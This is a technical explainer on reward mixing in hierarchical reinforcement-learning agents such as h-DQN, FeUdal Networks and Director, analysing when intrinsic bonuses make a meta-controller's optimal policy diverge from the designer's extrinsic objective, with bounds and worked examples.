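# Reward mixing in hierarchical agents: how a meta-controller's total reward can diverge from the designer's extrinsic objective

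## What is a hierarchical agent, and which reward does each level pursue?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, a number it receives after each action. In a video game the reward may be the points just scored; a robot may receive 1 when it finishes the job and 0 otherwise. A hierarchical agent has two levels. The upper level, or meta-controller, picks a subgoal every so often, such as reaching a door, and the lower level, or controller, takes the individual actions that lead there. (Some papers call them the manager and the worker.) *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), gives the usual reasons for building agents this way: the agent can explore further by trying subgoals than by trying single actions, it is easier to tell which decision earned a reward,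 and a skill learned for one task can be reused in another.

Hierarchical agents often learn from two kinds of reward. The designer specifies extrinsic reward for the task. The agent generates intrinsic reward itself, for instance when it reaches a subgoal or enters an unfamiliar state. Designers add intrinsic reward because extrinsic reward can be so rare that the agent has almost nothing to learn from. But they still judge the finished agent by extrinsic reward, and an agent trained on the sum of the two may learn behaviour that scores well on the sum but poorly on the task. This risk depends heavily on which level receives which reward, so it helps to begin with a design that keeps the two rewards separate.

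### States, policies and returns

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent observes a state $s$ and takes an action $a$, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

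The agent tries to maximise its discounted return,

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \cdots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a delay of 100 steps cuts a reward to about 37% of its face value. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the return the agent can expect from state $s$ if it follows $\pi$. Its close relative $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ first and following $\pi$ afterwards.

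Many agents learn $Q$ directly. After every step, a Q-learning agent moves its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state $s'$. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes takes a random one to explore. A deep Q-network (DQN) does the same with a neural network instead of a table, and trains on random samples from a replay memory, a store of past transitions.

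### Decisions that last several steps

None of this allows for a decision like "go to the door", which takes an unpredictable number of steps to carry out. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) supplied the usual fix, the option. An option has a policy, a termination condition that gives the probability of stopping in each state, and a set of states where it can start. In the paper's example of opening a door, the policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it. The option ends once the door is open, and it can start only where there is a door. A single action counts as a one-step option, so the upper level can choose either single actions or longer options.

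Sutton and colleagues' first theorem states that choosing among a fixed set of options, and running each to its end, is a semi-Markov decision process. This is a Markov decision process whose actions take varying amounts of time. Ordinary learning methods carry over with a little extra bookkeeping. If option $o$ starts in $s$ and ends $k$ steps later in $s'$, the upper level updates its estimate by

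$$Q(s,o) \leftarrow Q(s,o) + \alpha\Big[R + \gamma^k \max_{o'} Q(s',o') - Q(s,o)\Big]$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $R = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \cdots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k}$ is the discounted reward collected along the way. The exponent $k$ matters. Because of it, the upper level counts return exactly as an agent without a hierarchy (a "flat" agent) would, so longer decisions do not by themselves change the objective.

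The options available to an agent can change what it is able to achieve. Sutton and colleagues showed this in a small grid world of four rooms, with eight options that each lead to a doorway. When the goal was a doorway, planning with these options found an optimal policy in two sweeps over the states, while planning with single actions spread accurate values by only one cell per sweep. When the goal was in the middle of a room, the doorway options alone could never fully solve the task, because they all end in doorways, so the agent needed the single actions as well. An agent with too few options still pursues the right quantity, but is limited in how it can do so. Reward mixing is a different problem and needs a different remedy, because the agent may pursue the wrong quantity even when every behaviour is available.

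### h-DQN: one reward for each level

Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, joined the two-level idea to deep Q-networks and called the result h-DQN. The designer supplies a set of possible goals, and the agent then runs a loop:

1. The meta-controller observes the state and picks a goal $g$.
2. The controller observes the state and the goal, and takes an action.
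3. An internal critic, which is part of the agent, checks whether the new state satisfies the goal and pays the controller an intrinsic reward accordingly.
4. Meanwhile the agent adds any extrinsic reward from the environment to a running total for the meta-controller.
5. When the controller reaches the goal, or the episode ends, the agent files that total under the goal that the meta-controller chose. If the episode is still going, the meta-controller picks again.

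The critic's payments can be very simple. Rafati and Noelle (2018), in *Learning Representations in Model-Free Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, who build on the design, typically pay +1 for reaching the subgoal and −1 for any other step, so that dawdling costs something. (Their exact formula also lets harsher penalties from the environment through to the controller: bumping into a wall costs it the full −2.)

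Write $r^E$ for extrinsic reward and $r^I(g)$ for the critic's payment under goal $g$. The controller maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k\, r^I_{t+k+1}(g)$$

and the meta-controller maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k\, r^E_{t+k+1}.$$

Each level has its own Q-function and replay memory. The controller learns $Q_1(s,a;g)$, the value of an action given the current goal, from records the agent stores at every time step. The meta-controller learns $Q_2(s,g)$, the value of setting a goal, from records the agent stores once per goal. Each of these contains the starting state, the goal, the total extrinsic reward and the final state. The critic's intrinsic rewards never enter $Q_2$, so h-DQN is the unmixed baseline, in which the meta-controller's total reward is the extrinsic reward alone.

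Even a meta-controller that receives only extrinsic reward can rank plans wrongly if its discounting is off. h-DQN's update for $Q_2$ leaves out the exponent $k$. It adds up the extrinsic reward during a goal without discounting, then multiplies the value of whatever follows by a single $\gamma$, however long the goal took. Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$ and a reward of 1 lies at the end of two routes, one made of two ten-step goals and the other of a single hundred-step goal. With discounting at every step, the quick route is worth about 0.83 and the slow one about 0.37. Under h-DQN's update, the quick route is worth 0.99 and the slow one 1, so the meta-controller prefers the slow one.

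### What h-DQN achieved

Kulkarni and colleagues first tried the scheme on a chain of six states, using tables instead of neural networks. The agent starts in the second state, and the episode ends when it reaches the first. Choosing "left" always moves it left, while choosing "right" moves it right half the time and left otherwise. At the end of the episode, the agent receives a reward of 1 if it has visited the sixth state and 0.01 otherwise. Any state can serve as a goal, and the critic rewards the controller only for reaching the chosen one.

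Over ten runs, ordinary Q-learning settled on walking straight to the exit for a reward of 0.01. The hierarchical agent learned to set the fourth, fifth or sixth state as its goal and averaged about 0.13 per episode. Although the prize is 1, the best possible average is about 0.21, because an agent that always tries to go right reaches the far end before the exit only one time in five. If the controller still picks a random action one time in ten, as it did at the end of training, the best possible average drops to roughly 0.17.

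The subgoals helped a lot, but the experiment is a weak test of why. A flat policy of always choosing "right" would also earn 0.21, so Q-learning failed to find a good policy that was available to it. Q-learning was also at a disadvantage because the task breaks the Markov assumption. The final reward depends on where the agent has been, and the current state does not include that information. h-DQN can keep a goal for several steps, which gives it a little memory that the flat learner lacks.

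The second test was the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the first reward, 100 points for a key, comes only after a long and hazardous climb. Kulkarni and colleagues list a score of 0 for the basic DQN and 4.16 for the best earlier system. They gave h-DQN a custom detector that proposed objects on the screen as goals, trained the controller on randomly chosen goals for about 2.3 million steps, and then trained both levels together for another 2 million. The agent learned to fetch the key and open a door, scoring around 400 points per episode. Some of this improvement came from the detector, because it supplied goals that were worth reaching.

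These results are from 2016, and h-DQN did poorly in a more recent comparison. Ye, Chau and colleagues rebuilt it as a baseline for *Boosting Deep Reinforcement Learning using Pretraining with Logical Options* (2026), where it peaked at 112 points in the game *Seaquest* and 322 in *Kangaroo*. PPO, a standard flat method, averaged 3,247 and 14,592. They had no public code to work from and found the agent unstable, so the low scores may be due as much to their version as to the original.

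The division of rewards has lasted better. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called NEXUS in which each skill has its own reward function, which a language model can write from the game's manual. The learned versions of the upper level train on the environment's original reward. NEXUS chooses a skill at every time step, so it avoids the discounting problem. *Hierarchical Soft Actor-Critic for Sparse-Reward Long-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides rewards the same way. The lower level earns reward for reducing its distance to the subgoal, and the upper level maximises extrinsic return.

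Other designers give the upper level intrinsic reward as well. The manager in *S3* (2026) receives the environment's reward plus an intrinsic term, and the manager in Director, an agent from 2022, also receives an exploration bonus. Lower-level rewards vary too. According to a survey by Klissarov and colleagues, Dayan and Hinton argued in 1993 that the lower level should learn from intrinsic reward alone, while in 2017 Vezhnevets and colleagues gave it both intrinsic and extrinsic reward, and Bacon and colleagues used no intrinsic reward. Klissarov and colleagues add that nobody has yet examined these trade-offs thoroughly.

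### The mixed objective

To compare such designs, let $\pi$ stand for the behaviour of the whole agent, both levels together, and define

$$J_E(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r^E_{t+1}\Big], \qquad J_I(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r^I_{t+1}\Big].$$

The designer's objective, $J_E$, is the expected discounted sum of extrinsic reward, and $J_I$ is the same sum for whatever intrinsic reward the upper level receives. The extrinsic reward may express the designer's wishes imperfectly. In *Kangaroo*, for example, the player is supposed to climb to a captive joey, but Ye and colleagues found that three standard agents each scored around 14,000 points without ever reaching the second floor. Whether the extrinsic reward deserves priority is a separate question.

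An upper level that trains on both rewards maximises the mixed objective

$$J_E(\pi) + \lambda J_I(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \big(r^E_{t+1} + \lambda\, r^I_{t+1}\big)\Big]$$

where the mixing weight $\lambda$ sets how much a unit of intrinsic reward counts against a unit of extrinsic reward. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) writes the objective in this form for a flat agent. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the meta-controller of h-DQN.

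Let $\pi^*_E$ be a policy that maximises $J_E$, and $\pi^*_\lambda$ one that maximises the mixture. When does $\pi^*_\lambda$ fail to maximise $J_E$, and how large is the loss, $J_E(\pi^*_E) - J_E(\pi^*_\lambda)$? *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022), which also concerns flat agents, points out that maximising the sum does not guarantee maximising the extrinsic part. That argument does not depend on the number of levels, so it applies to a meta-controller whenever its reward includes an intrinsic term.

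## How does an intrinsic reward get into the meta-controller's total, and why?

Designers decide whether a meta-controller's total includes an intrinsic reward, and many leave it out, as Kulkarni and colleagues did in h-DQN. Two agents from 2017 also train the upper level on extrinsic reward alone, but give some of that reward to the lower level too. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) also rewards the lower level for moving in a direction that the upper level sets. *Feature Control as Intrinsic Motivation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Dilokthanakul, Pawlowski and colleagues, 2017) rewards it for changing a chosen part of the screen or a chosen feature inside the agent's own neural network. *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022) introduces Director, which instead adds an exploration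 bonus to the upper level's extrinsic reward and gives the lower level only goal reward.

| Design | Upper level's reward | Lower level's reward |
|---|---|---|
| h-DQN | extrinsic | subgoal |
| FeUdal Networks | extrinsic | extrinsic + α × goal |
| Feature control | extrinsic | β × extrinsic + (1 − β) × feature |
| Director | extrinsic + exploration bonus | goal |
| Director, variant | extrinsic + exploration bonus | goal + 0.5 × extrinsic |

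Of these agents, only Director has a meta-controller with a mixing weight λ above zero.

Besides exploration bonuses, designers often add a measure of learning progress to the upper level's reward when the extrinsic reward is sparse or misleading, according to Klissarov and colleagues. They do this so that the upper level also picks options from which the agent will learn something. Learning progress is too hard to compute, so designers use stand-ins, such as how fast the agent's competence at a skill is changing.

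Deeper hierarchies can also mix rewards, though less obviously. *Feudal Graph Reinforcement Learning* (2023) places sub-managers between the top manager and the workers. Each sub-manager receives the environment's reward plus an intrinsic reward for following commands from above. It also sets goals for the level below, so its choice of goals depends on a mixed total even without an exploration bonus.

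### Why pay the lower level extrinsic reward?

In FeUdal Networks, the manager's goal $g_t$ is a direction in the network's internal representation of the game. The worker earns intrinsic reward when the state moves that way:

$$r^I_t = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} \cos\big(s_t - s_{t-i},\; g_{t-i}\big)$$

Here $s_t$ is the internal state, and $c$ is the manager's horizon, 10 steps in the experiments. The cosine is 1 when the state has moved exactly in the chosen direction and −1 when it has moved the opposite way. The worker maximises its extrinsic return plus $\alpha$ times its intrinsic return. The manager learns to choose directions that lead to high extrinsic return, and it receives no training signal from the worker. Vezhnevets and colleagues blocked that signal because a manager that learned through the worker's errors would produce goals with no meaning of their own.

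Vezhnevets and colleagues tested Dayan and Hinton's stricter rule by training the worker on intrinsic reward alone. That agent did better than their other altered versions but worse than the full agent. They also varied $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Higher values clearly went with higher scores in the Atari games *Gravitar* and *Amidar*, but the best value could be lower in other games.

The feature-control agent gives a more concrete picture of what the lower level gains. Its meta-controller picks a target every 100 steps, and the sub-controller receives

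$$r_t = \beta\, r^E_t + (1-\beta)\, r^I_t.$$

Dilokthanakul and colleagues tried five values of $\beta$ on four Atari games, averaging over four runs. With $\beta = 0$, where the sub-controller receives no extrinsic reward, the agent did very poorly. The best value was 0.75 in all four games. In one sequence from *Montezuma's Revenge*, the meta-controller chose a patch of screen at the ladder that leads to the key, and the character went there. The meta-controller then moved the patch elsewhere, but the sub-controller ignored it and collected the key. Subgoals are coarse, and some extrinsic reward lets the sub-controller depart from them when there is something better to do.

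The weight of 0.75 is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the two rewards. Dilokthanakul and colleagues scale the intrinsic reward to at most 0.05 per step and clip extrinsic rewards to at most 1. With $\beta = 0.75$, a full extrinsic reward adds 0.75 to the sub-controller's reward and a step of perfect control adds at most 0.0125, so one full extrinsic reward equals 60 perfect steps. With the same $\beta$ but an intrinsic scale ten times larger, it would equal only six.

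They later reported in an update that a flat agent trained on the same mixture of extrinsic and feature-control reward did as well in *Montezuma's Revenge* as the hierarchical one. They concluded that the meta-controller's decisions had contributed little and that the benefit came mainly from the extra reward. They also acknowledged that such a reward may skew the definition of the task. That risk is greater for the flat agent because its only policy is trained on the mixture, while the hierarchical agent's meta-controller still chose its targets by extrinsic reward alone.

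### Director: an exploration bonus at the top

Hafner and colleagues raise a similar doubt about earlier hierarchical agents. If the lower level needs extrinsic reward to succeed, it may be solving the task by itself, with the upper level contributing little. They therefore built Director so that, in its standard form, the worker receives no extrinsic reward and the agent can pursue the task only through the manager's goals.

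Director first learns a world model, a neural network that summarises what the agent has seen as a vector of 1,024 numbers and predicts how that vector will change. Both levels, the manager and the worker, train on trajectories that this model generates. Choosing a goal directly from such vectors would be hard, so Director also trains a goal autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses each vector into a short code and a decoder learns to rebuild the vector from that code. Every eight steps the manager picks a code, the decoder turns it into a goal vector, and the worker earns reward for bringing the state close to that vector. Because every goal lasts the same number of steps, Director avoids h-DQN's discounting problem.

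The exploration bonus comes from the same autoencoder:

$$r^{\text{expl}}_t = \big\lVert \mathrm{dec}(z) - s_{t+1} \big\rVert^2, \qquad z \sim \mathrm{enc}(z \mid s_{t+1}).$$

The intrinsic reward is the squared error the autoencoder makes when it compresses and rebuilds the new state. The autoencoder trains on the agent's stored experience, so it should rebuild familiar states well and unfamiliar ones badly. The meta-controller receives this error as reward, which encourages it to send the worker to states the agent has rarely visited.

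Hafner and colleagues add the bonus because the worker gets the most practice at reaching states that the agent visits often. Without some incentive to visit new states, the agent could keep returning to familiar ones, and the manager would never learn about the rest. A separate policy could do the exploring, but Director's manager both explores and pursues the task reward.

The main test was a set of four mazes in which a simulated four-legged robot had to reach a fixed spot, controlling the torque at each joint and seeing only through its own camera. It received reward only while it was at the goal. Earlier maze experiments had made the task easier by supplying the robot's coordinates, a view from above or a reward for getting closer. Over five runs per maze, Director learned to reach the goal reliably in all four. Dreamer, a flat agent that also learns from a world model, succeeded only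 in the smallest.

Dreamer has no exploration bonus, so Hafner and colleagues also ran Plan2Explore, a flat agent that has one, and weighted its two returns as in Director. It made some progress in the smallest maze but never mastered it, because its erratic movements often flipped the robot over. Plan2Explore's bonus rewards disagreement among several predictive models, which Director's does not, so this comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the hierarchy.

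In a second experiment, Hafner and colleagues gave the bonus to the manager, the worker, both or neither. In the large maze, the agent learned successfully only when the manager had the bonus, and giving it to the worker as well hurt performance, again because of chaotic leg movements. On standard benchmarks, where rewards come sooner, the agent did not need the bonus. This is good evidence that adding the bonus to the manager's reward can help an agent find an extrinsic reward it would otherwise miss. The experiment does not show how much the bonus hurts performance once the agent has found that reward, because Hafner and colleagues tested the manager only with a weight of 0.1 and with no bonus.

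A variant of Director also gives the worker extrinsic reward, at half the weight of the goal reward. The standard worker already handled a wide range of tasks by following goals alone. With the extra reward, Director matched Dreamer on the standard benchmarks and had a higher median score, relative to human players, across 55 Atari games. So extrinsic reward helps Director's lower level too, apparently with fine details that the manager's goals leave out, but Director depends on it much less than the feature-control agent did.

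### What normalisation does to the mixing weight

Director's manager has two critics, networks that estimate future return, one for extrinsic reward and one for the intrinsic bonus. It divides each return by a running estimate of that return's standard deviation, then adds the two with weights of 1.0 for extrinsic return and 0.1 for the bonus. The weights therefore set the relative weight of the rescaled returns, not of the raw rewards. The rescaling lets Hafner and colleagues use the same weights for every task, although a good score may be 20 in one game and 100,000 in another.

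The following calculation is not theirs. Let $A_E$ be the advantage of a choice in extrinsic return, meaning how far the return exceeds the critic's estimate, and let $A_I$ be the same for the bonus. With standard deviations $\sigma_E$ and $\sigma_I$, the manager learns from

$$1.0\,\frac{A_E}{\sigma_E} + 0.1\,\frac{A_I}{\sigma_I}.$$

Multiplying by $\sigma_E$ does not change which choices come out ahead, and gives

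$$A_E + \lambda A_I, \qquad \lambda = 0.1\,\frac{\sigma_E}{\sigma_I}.$$

The weight in raw units, $\lambda$, depends on how spread out the returns are at that point in training. If $\sigma_E = 10$, then $\lambda$ is 2 when $\sigma_I = 0.5$ and rises to 20 if $\sigma_I$ falls to 0.05 as the agent gets used to its surroundings.

The raw novelty bonus fades as the world becomes familiar, but its weight grows to match, so the extrinsic reward does not come to dominate the manager's choices as one might expect it to. In both cases, one standard deviation of extra bonus offsets the loss of one unit of extrinsic return ($2 \times 0.5$ or $20 \times 0.05$).

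The weight λ can also fall, because $\sigma_E$ shrinks when an agent masters a task and its extrinsic returns become steady. λ changes gradually because the running estimate has a decay rate of 0.999 and so averages over roughly the last thousand updates. A bonus that is equal everywhere has no effect on the manager's choices, however large its weight. The danger is that the division enlarges small leftover differences between states, which may be little more than noise in the autoencoder.

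A lower limit on the standard deviation would prevent this. If the manager never divided the bonus by less than 1, λ could not exceed 1 in the example, and the bonus's contribution to the total would shrink as the bonus did. The appendix on Director's training gives the decay rate but mentions no lower limit. DreamerV3, a later flat agent, does have a lower limit on its divisor. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) warn that dividing by a standard deviation near zero can drastically amplify rewards, whatever their size. DreamerV3 divides returns by the distance between their 5th and 95th percentiles, or by 1 if that distance is less than 1. Their concern was sparse extrinsic reward, but the same arithmetic applies to a shrinking bonus.

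Normalisation changes λ during training, so Director's manager has no single mixed objective $J_E + \lambda J_I$, and the designer does not directly set the final λ. How far λ moves in a real run depends on the two deviations, and Director still solved its mazes.

### Does maximising a bonus mean exploring?

The argument for giving the meta-controller an intrinsic bonus assumes that an agent that collects a lot of the bonus also learns a lot about its environment. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett tested that assumption mathematically in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026). They studied flat agents with no extrinsic reward and asked how a policy that perfectly maximised an intrinsic reward would behave. Any failure therefore comes from the reward rather than the learning algorithm.

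Their main example is a machine with an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. At startup the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes:

- **Inspection** reveals at once whether the alarm will ever ring. The display then stays off.
- **Play** keeps the display on but never reveals the answer. At each display step, the agent picks one of two digits by pressing a button, and a fair coin flip determines the colour.

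In both modes the agent hears the alarm if it rings. It also knows from the start how the display works, so it learns nothing from watching the display.

Inspection is the better choice in the sense that an inspecting agent's record can be turned into one just like a playing agent's, by copying the alarm readings and using coin flips for the display. The reverse is impossible because, however long a playing agent has waited in silence, the alarm may still be about to ring or may never ring. In the worst case, a playing agent's record lets it answer the startup question no better than a coin flip would.

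Several standard intrinsic rewards nevertheless favour play.

**Count-based bonuses** give more reward for observations the agent has seen less often. In the version Viteri and colleagues analyse, an observation that has already occurred $N$ times gives a bonus of $1/\sqrt{N+1}$. After inspection, almost every observation is the same blank, whereas the display keeps producing four different observations. By a rough calculation, an inspecting agent collects a total bonus of about 60 over 1,000 steps, and a playing agent collects about 110. Viteri and colleagues prove that if the agent adds up the bonus over 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises the total skips inspection.

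**Prediction-error bonuses** reward the agent for observations it thought unlikely. Viteri and colleagues assume that the agent initially assigns a 50% chance to the alarm ever ringing. Either startup choice then yields two bits of surprise on average, where one bit is the surprise of a fair coin flip. After that, the coloured display adds one bit each time it changes, while the blank display adds none. The agent knows that the colours are random but still cannot predict them, so the bonuses never stop. Policies that maximise this bonus skip inspection at every discount factor between 0 and 1.

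**Empowerment** rewards the agent for influence over what it will observe. A playing agent can always choose the next digit, which is worth one bit at each display step. Inspecting gives up that control, so again the best policies never inspect.

Viteri and colleagues found related failures in three other objectives, in separate small environments where one action reveals an unknown fact. An objective that rewards visiting states as evenly as possible makes the agent avoid that action altogether. One that rewards variety in both actions and outcomes makes the agent take it only a third of the time. DIAYN, a method for learning a set of distinct skills, makes the agent take it at most half the time.

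Rewards for changes in the agent's beliefs do better. The best known is information gain, which measures how much an observation reduces the agent's uncertainty about which possible world it is in. Viteri and colleagues tested four rewards of this type, and all four favour inspection at every discount factor below 1.

Two of the four rewards fail in another example, where the agent can either learn four unknown bits at once or learn three of them one at a time and never the fourth. One of the failing rewards is the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of the 16 possible worlds. It gives the agent 1.875 for learning all four bits at once and 1 for each of the three single-bit steps, so the agent gets a higher total, 3, by never learning the fourth bit. Information gain doesn't have this problem because it gives four bits of reward for learning all four and three for learning only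 three.

Even information gain stops favouring inspection if the agent does not discount future rewards, because the agent then expects to gain two bits in total from the alarm whether it inspects or waits. The problem comes from the infinite number of possible delays. As the silence goes on, a late alarm remains possible but becomes so improbable that it hardly affects the agent's average uncertainty.

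Viteri and colleagues prove that the problem disappears when there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent initially gives each a positive probability. Undiscounted information gain then always ranks a strictly more informative policy higher. So does any reward that adds up the changes in a continuous, strictly convex score of the agent's beliefs. If every world has probability at least $a$, an average error of $\varepsilon$ means an error of at most $\varepsilon/a$ in any one world, so no world is negligible. They extend the result to some infinite sets of worlds under stricter conditions.

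Bonuses may still help in practice because an agent in training tries many policies before it settles on one, and may learn things along the way that its final policy would never discover. But a manager that maximises a count-based or prediction-error bonus has no general reason to seek out the facts that matter for the task, and being part of a hierarchy does not give it one.

Viteri and colleagues did not analyse Director's bonus, which differs from surprise in a way that could help. An autoencoder can learn to rebuild a coloured digit it has seen many times, even if the digit was unpredictable, so the raw bonus for watching the display could fade. But normalisation might then scale up what remained. The case for Director's bonus therefore rests on experiments like the large maze, where the agent could not learn the task without it.

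## When does the mixed reward favour a different policy from the designer's?

A policy that maximises $J_E + \lambda J_I$ gives up extrinsic return only if it gains enough intrinsic return to make up for it. This limits how much extrinsic return the designer can lose, sometimes to zero. It holds with or without a hierarchy. For a meta-controller, the policies being compared choose subgoals differently but use the same controller to carry them out.

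### A limit on the loss

As before, let $\pi^*_E$ maximise $J_E$ and let $\pi^*_\lambda$ maximise the mixture. On the mixture, $\pi^*_\lambda$ scores at least as well as any other policy, including $\pi^*_E$:

$$J_E(\pi^*_\lambda) + \lambda J_I(\pi^*_\lambda) \;\ge\; J_E(\pi^*_E) + \lambda J_I(\pi^*_E).$$

Rearranging gives

$$J_E(\pi^*_E) - J_E(\pi^*_\lambda) \;\le\; \lambda\,\big[J_I(\pi^*_\lambda) - J_I(\pi^*_E)\big].$$

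The left side is the designer's loss, and the right side is the mixing weight λ times the extra intrinsic return that the mixed policy collects. Writing the first inequality for two different weights and adding the results shows that raising λ can never increase the extrinsic return of a perfectly trained agent, so if a larger λ helps in practice, it does so because training is imperfect.

A designer can estimate the right side before training. If the bonus lies between 0 and $b$ at every decision, no policy can collect more than $b/(1-\gamma)$, so the loss is at most $\lambda b/(1-\gamma)$. According to *Correlated Proxies* (2024), research on robust decision processes has studied a similar condition, where the training reward differs from the true reward by at most a constant at each step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, even a difference of 0.1 per step can add up to 10 over an episode.

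The same reasoning gives a condition under which the best policy survives. Let $\Delta$ be the gap in extrinsic return between the best policy and the next best, and let $R_I$ be the difference between the highest and lowest possible $J_I$. Any worse policy loses at least $\Delta$ in extrinsic return and gains at most $\lambda R_I$ from the bonus. So if

$$\lambda R_I < \Delta,$$

the policy that maximises the mixture also maximises $J_E$. If several policies tie for the best extrinsic return, the bonus only decides between them.

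For this condition, it is enough to measure $\Delta$ between policies that never choose at random. If random choice is allowed, there is no "next best" policy, because one that takes the best option 99.9% of the time is nearly as good as the best, and one that takes it 99.99% of the time is closer still. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The possible frequencies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners are policies that never choose at random. Expected return is a linear function on this solid, so some corner always attains the maximum.

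The picture also explains why behaviour can change abruptly. Adding a bonus tilts the direction in which return increases. After a small tilt, the same corner is still the best policy, but past a critical angle the best policy is a different corner, which may be far away.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this with flat agents in small simulated worlds. They drew two reward functions at random and blended them as $(1-t)R_0 + tR_1$, which is the mixed reward of this report with $\lambda = t/(1-t)$. They trained agents on the blend with increasing optimisation pressure. In 19.3% of the experiments, the return under $R_0$ rose and then fell. Since $R_1$ was random, a designer cannot use that percentage to estimate how often a novelty bonus would have the same effect. They also found the problem less severe in agents with a lower discount factor, which are more short-sighted.

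### Finish or wander

A small example shows why the discount factor matters. A meta-controller has two options. "Finish" completes the task, gives an extrinsic reward of 10 and ends the episode. "Wander" gives no extrinsic reward but a bonus of 0.5, and the meta-controller then chooses again. The discount per decision is 0.95, which is approximately what a discount of 0.99 per step gives if each option lasts five steps.

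Finishing at once gives $J_E = 10$ and $J_I = 0$. Wandering forever gives $J_E = 0$ and

$$J_I = \frac{0.5}{1-0.95} = 10,$$

so its mixed return is $10\lambda$. Wandering forever wins once λ exceeds 1.

Depending on λ, the agent does best to finish either immediately or never. If it wanders $n$ times and then finishes, $J_E = 10 \times 0.95^n$ and $J_I = 10 - J_E$. Its mixed return is $10\lambda + (1-\lambda)J_E$, which rises with $J_E$ when λ is below 1 and falls with it when λ is above 1. The designer's return therefore drops from 10 at λ = 0.99 to 0 at λ = 1.01. The safe condition gives the same threshold, because $\Delta$ and $R_I$ are both 10. The limit on the loss is nearly exact just above the threshold but loose for larger λ. At λ = 3 the limit is 30, while the designer can lose only 10.

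If the discount factor rises to 0.99, wandering forever has an intrinsic return of $0.5/0.01 = 50$, so it has the higher mixed return once λ exceeds 0.2. The rewards are unchanged, but the agent gives more weight to future bonuses.

h-DQN's error of discounting once per goal would therefore be more serious if a designer added a bonus to its meta-controller. With five-step options and $\gamma = 0.99$, the switch would come at λ = 0.2, when correct discounting would put it close to 1.

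Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, used this kind of check when designing an experiment with flat agents. One of their tasks, MysteryPath, has an invisible path across a grid, and a wrong step sends the agent back to the start. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. In one version, they added a distracting reward of about 0.0008 for each return to a familiar tile. With a discount factor of 0.995, an agent that only revisited tiles could collect at most 0.156, so they concluded that the best policy was unchanged. The goal reward is discounted too, which narrows the margin, but even at the time limit of 128 steps it is worth about 0.53, still well above 0.156.

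The safe condition guarantees that the distracting reward doesn't change which policy is best, but agents can still learn a different one. Five kinds of memory network had success rates of 0.14 to 0.20 without the distracting reward and 0.02 to 0.07 with it.

The example also refutes a claim in an appendix to *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration* (2025) that an intrinsic reward never changes the optimal policy if it depends only on the state. The agent can receive the wandering bonus just for being in the place where it wanders, so the bonus can depend only on the state and still change the best policy. The conclusion of the appendix's proof would follow if every policy collected the same total bonus, but policies that visit different states generally collect different totals.

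### When the bonus fades

Novelty bonuses usually shrink with repetition, and one might hope that this solves the problem. Suppose the $n$-th decision to wander gives a bonus of $2/\sqrt{n}$, with λ = 1 and a discount of 0.95. Delaying the finish by one decision reduces its value from 10 to 9.5, so wandering once more is worthwhile as long as

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{n}} > 0.5.$$

This holds for the first 15 decisions, and at the 16th the two sides are equal. The agent wanders 15 times and then finishes. Its extrinsic return is $10 \times 0.95^{15}$, or about 4.6, and bonuses of about 10.0 bring its mixed return to 14.6, compared with 10 for finishing at once. By the time the agent finishes, the bonus has faded to a quarter of its original size and the designer has lost more than half of the extrinsic return.

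A designer who looks only at the undiscounted score can easily miss this loss, because the agent still gets the full 10 in every episode. The only sign of a problem is that the agent is slow. But if the episode has a time limit of 15 decisions, the agent scores 0.

| Mixing weight λ | Discount per decision | Decisions spent wandering | Extrinsic return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 3 | 8.6 |
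| 1 | 0.95 | 15 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 63 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 99 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 399 | 0.2 |

Doubling the weight roughly quadruples the time spent wandering, because a bonus proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ halves only when $n$ quadruples.

The loss also depends on when the count resets. Malegaonkar and colleagues distinguish global bonuses, which compare a state with everything the agent has ever seen, from episodic bonuses, which reset at the start of each episode. With a global count, the agent in the example would begin its second episode at $n = 16$ and could finish immediately, so the loss would be temporary, though normalisation like Director's could scale the faded bonus back up. With an episodic count, the agent would wander 15 times in every episode, however long it trained.

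### Keeping the best policy without ranking the rest correctly

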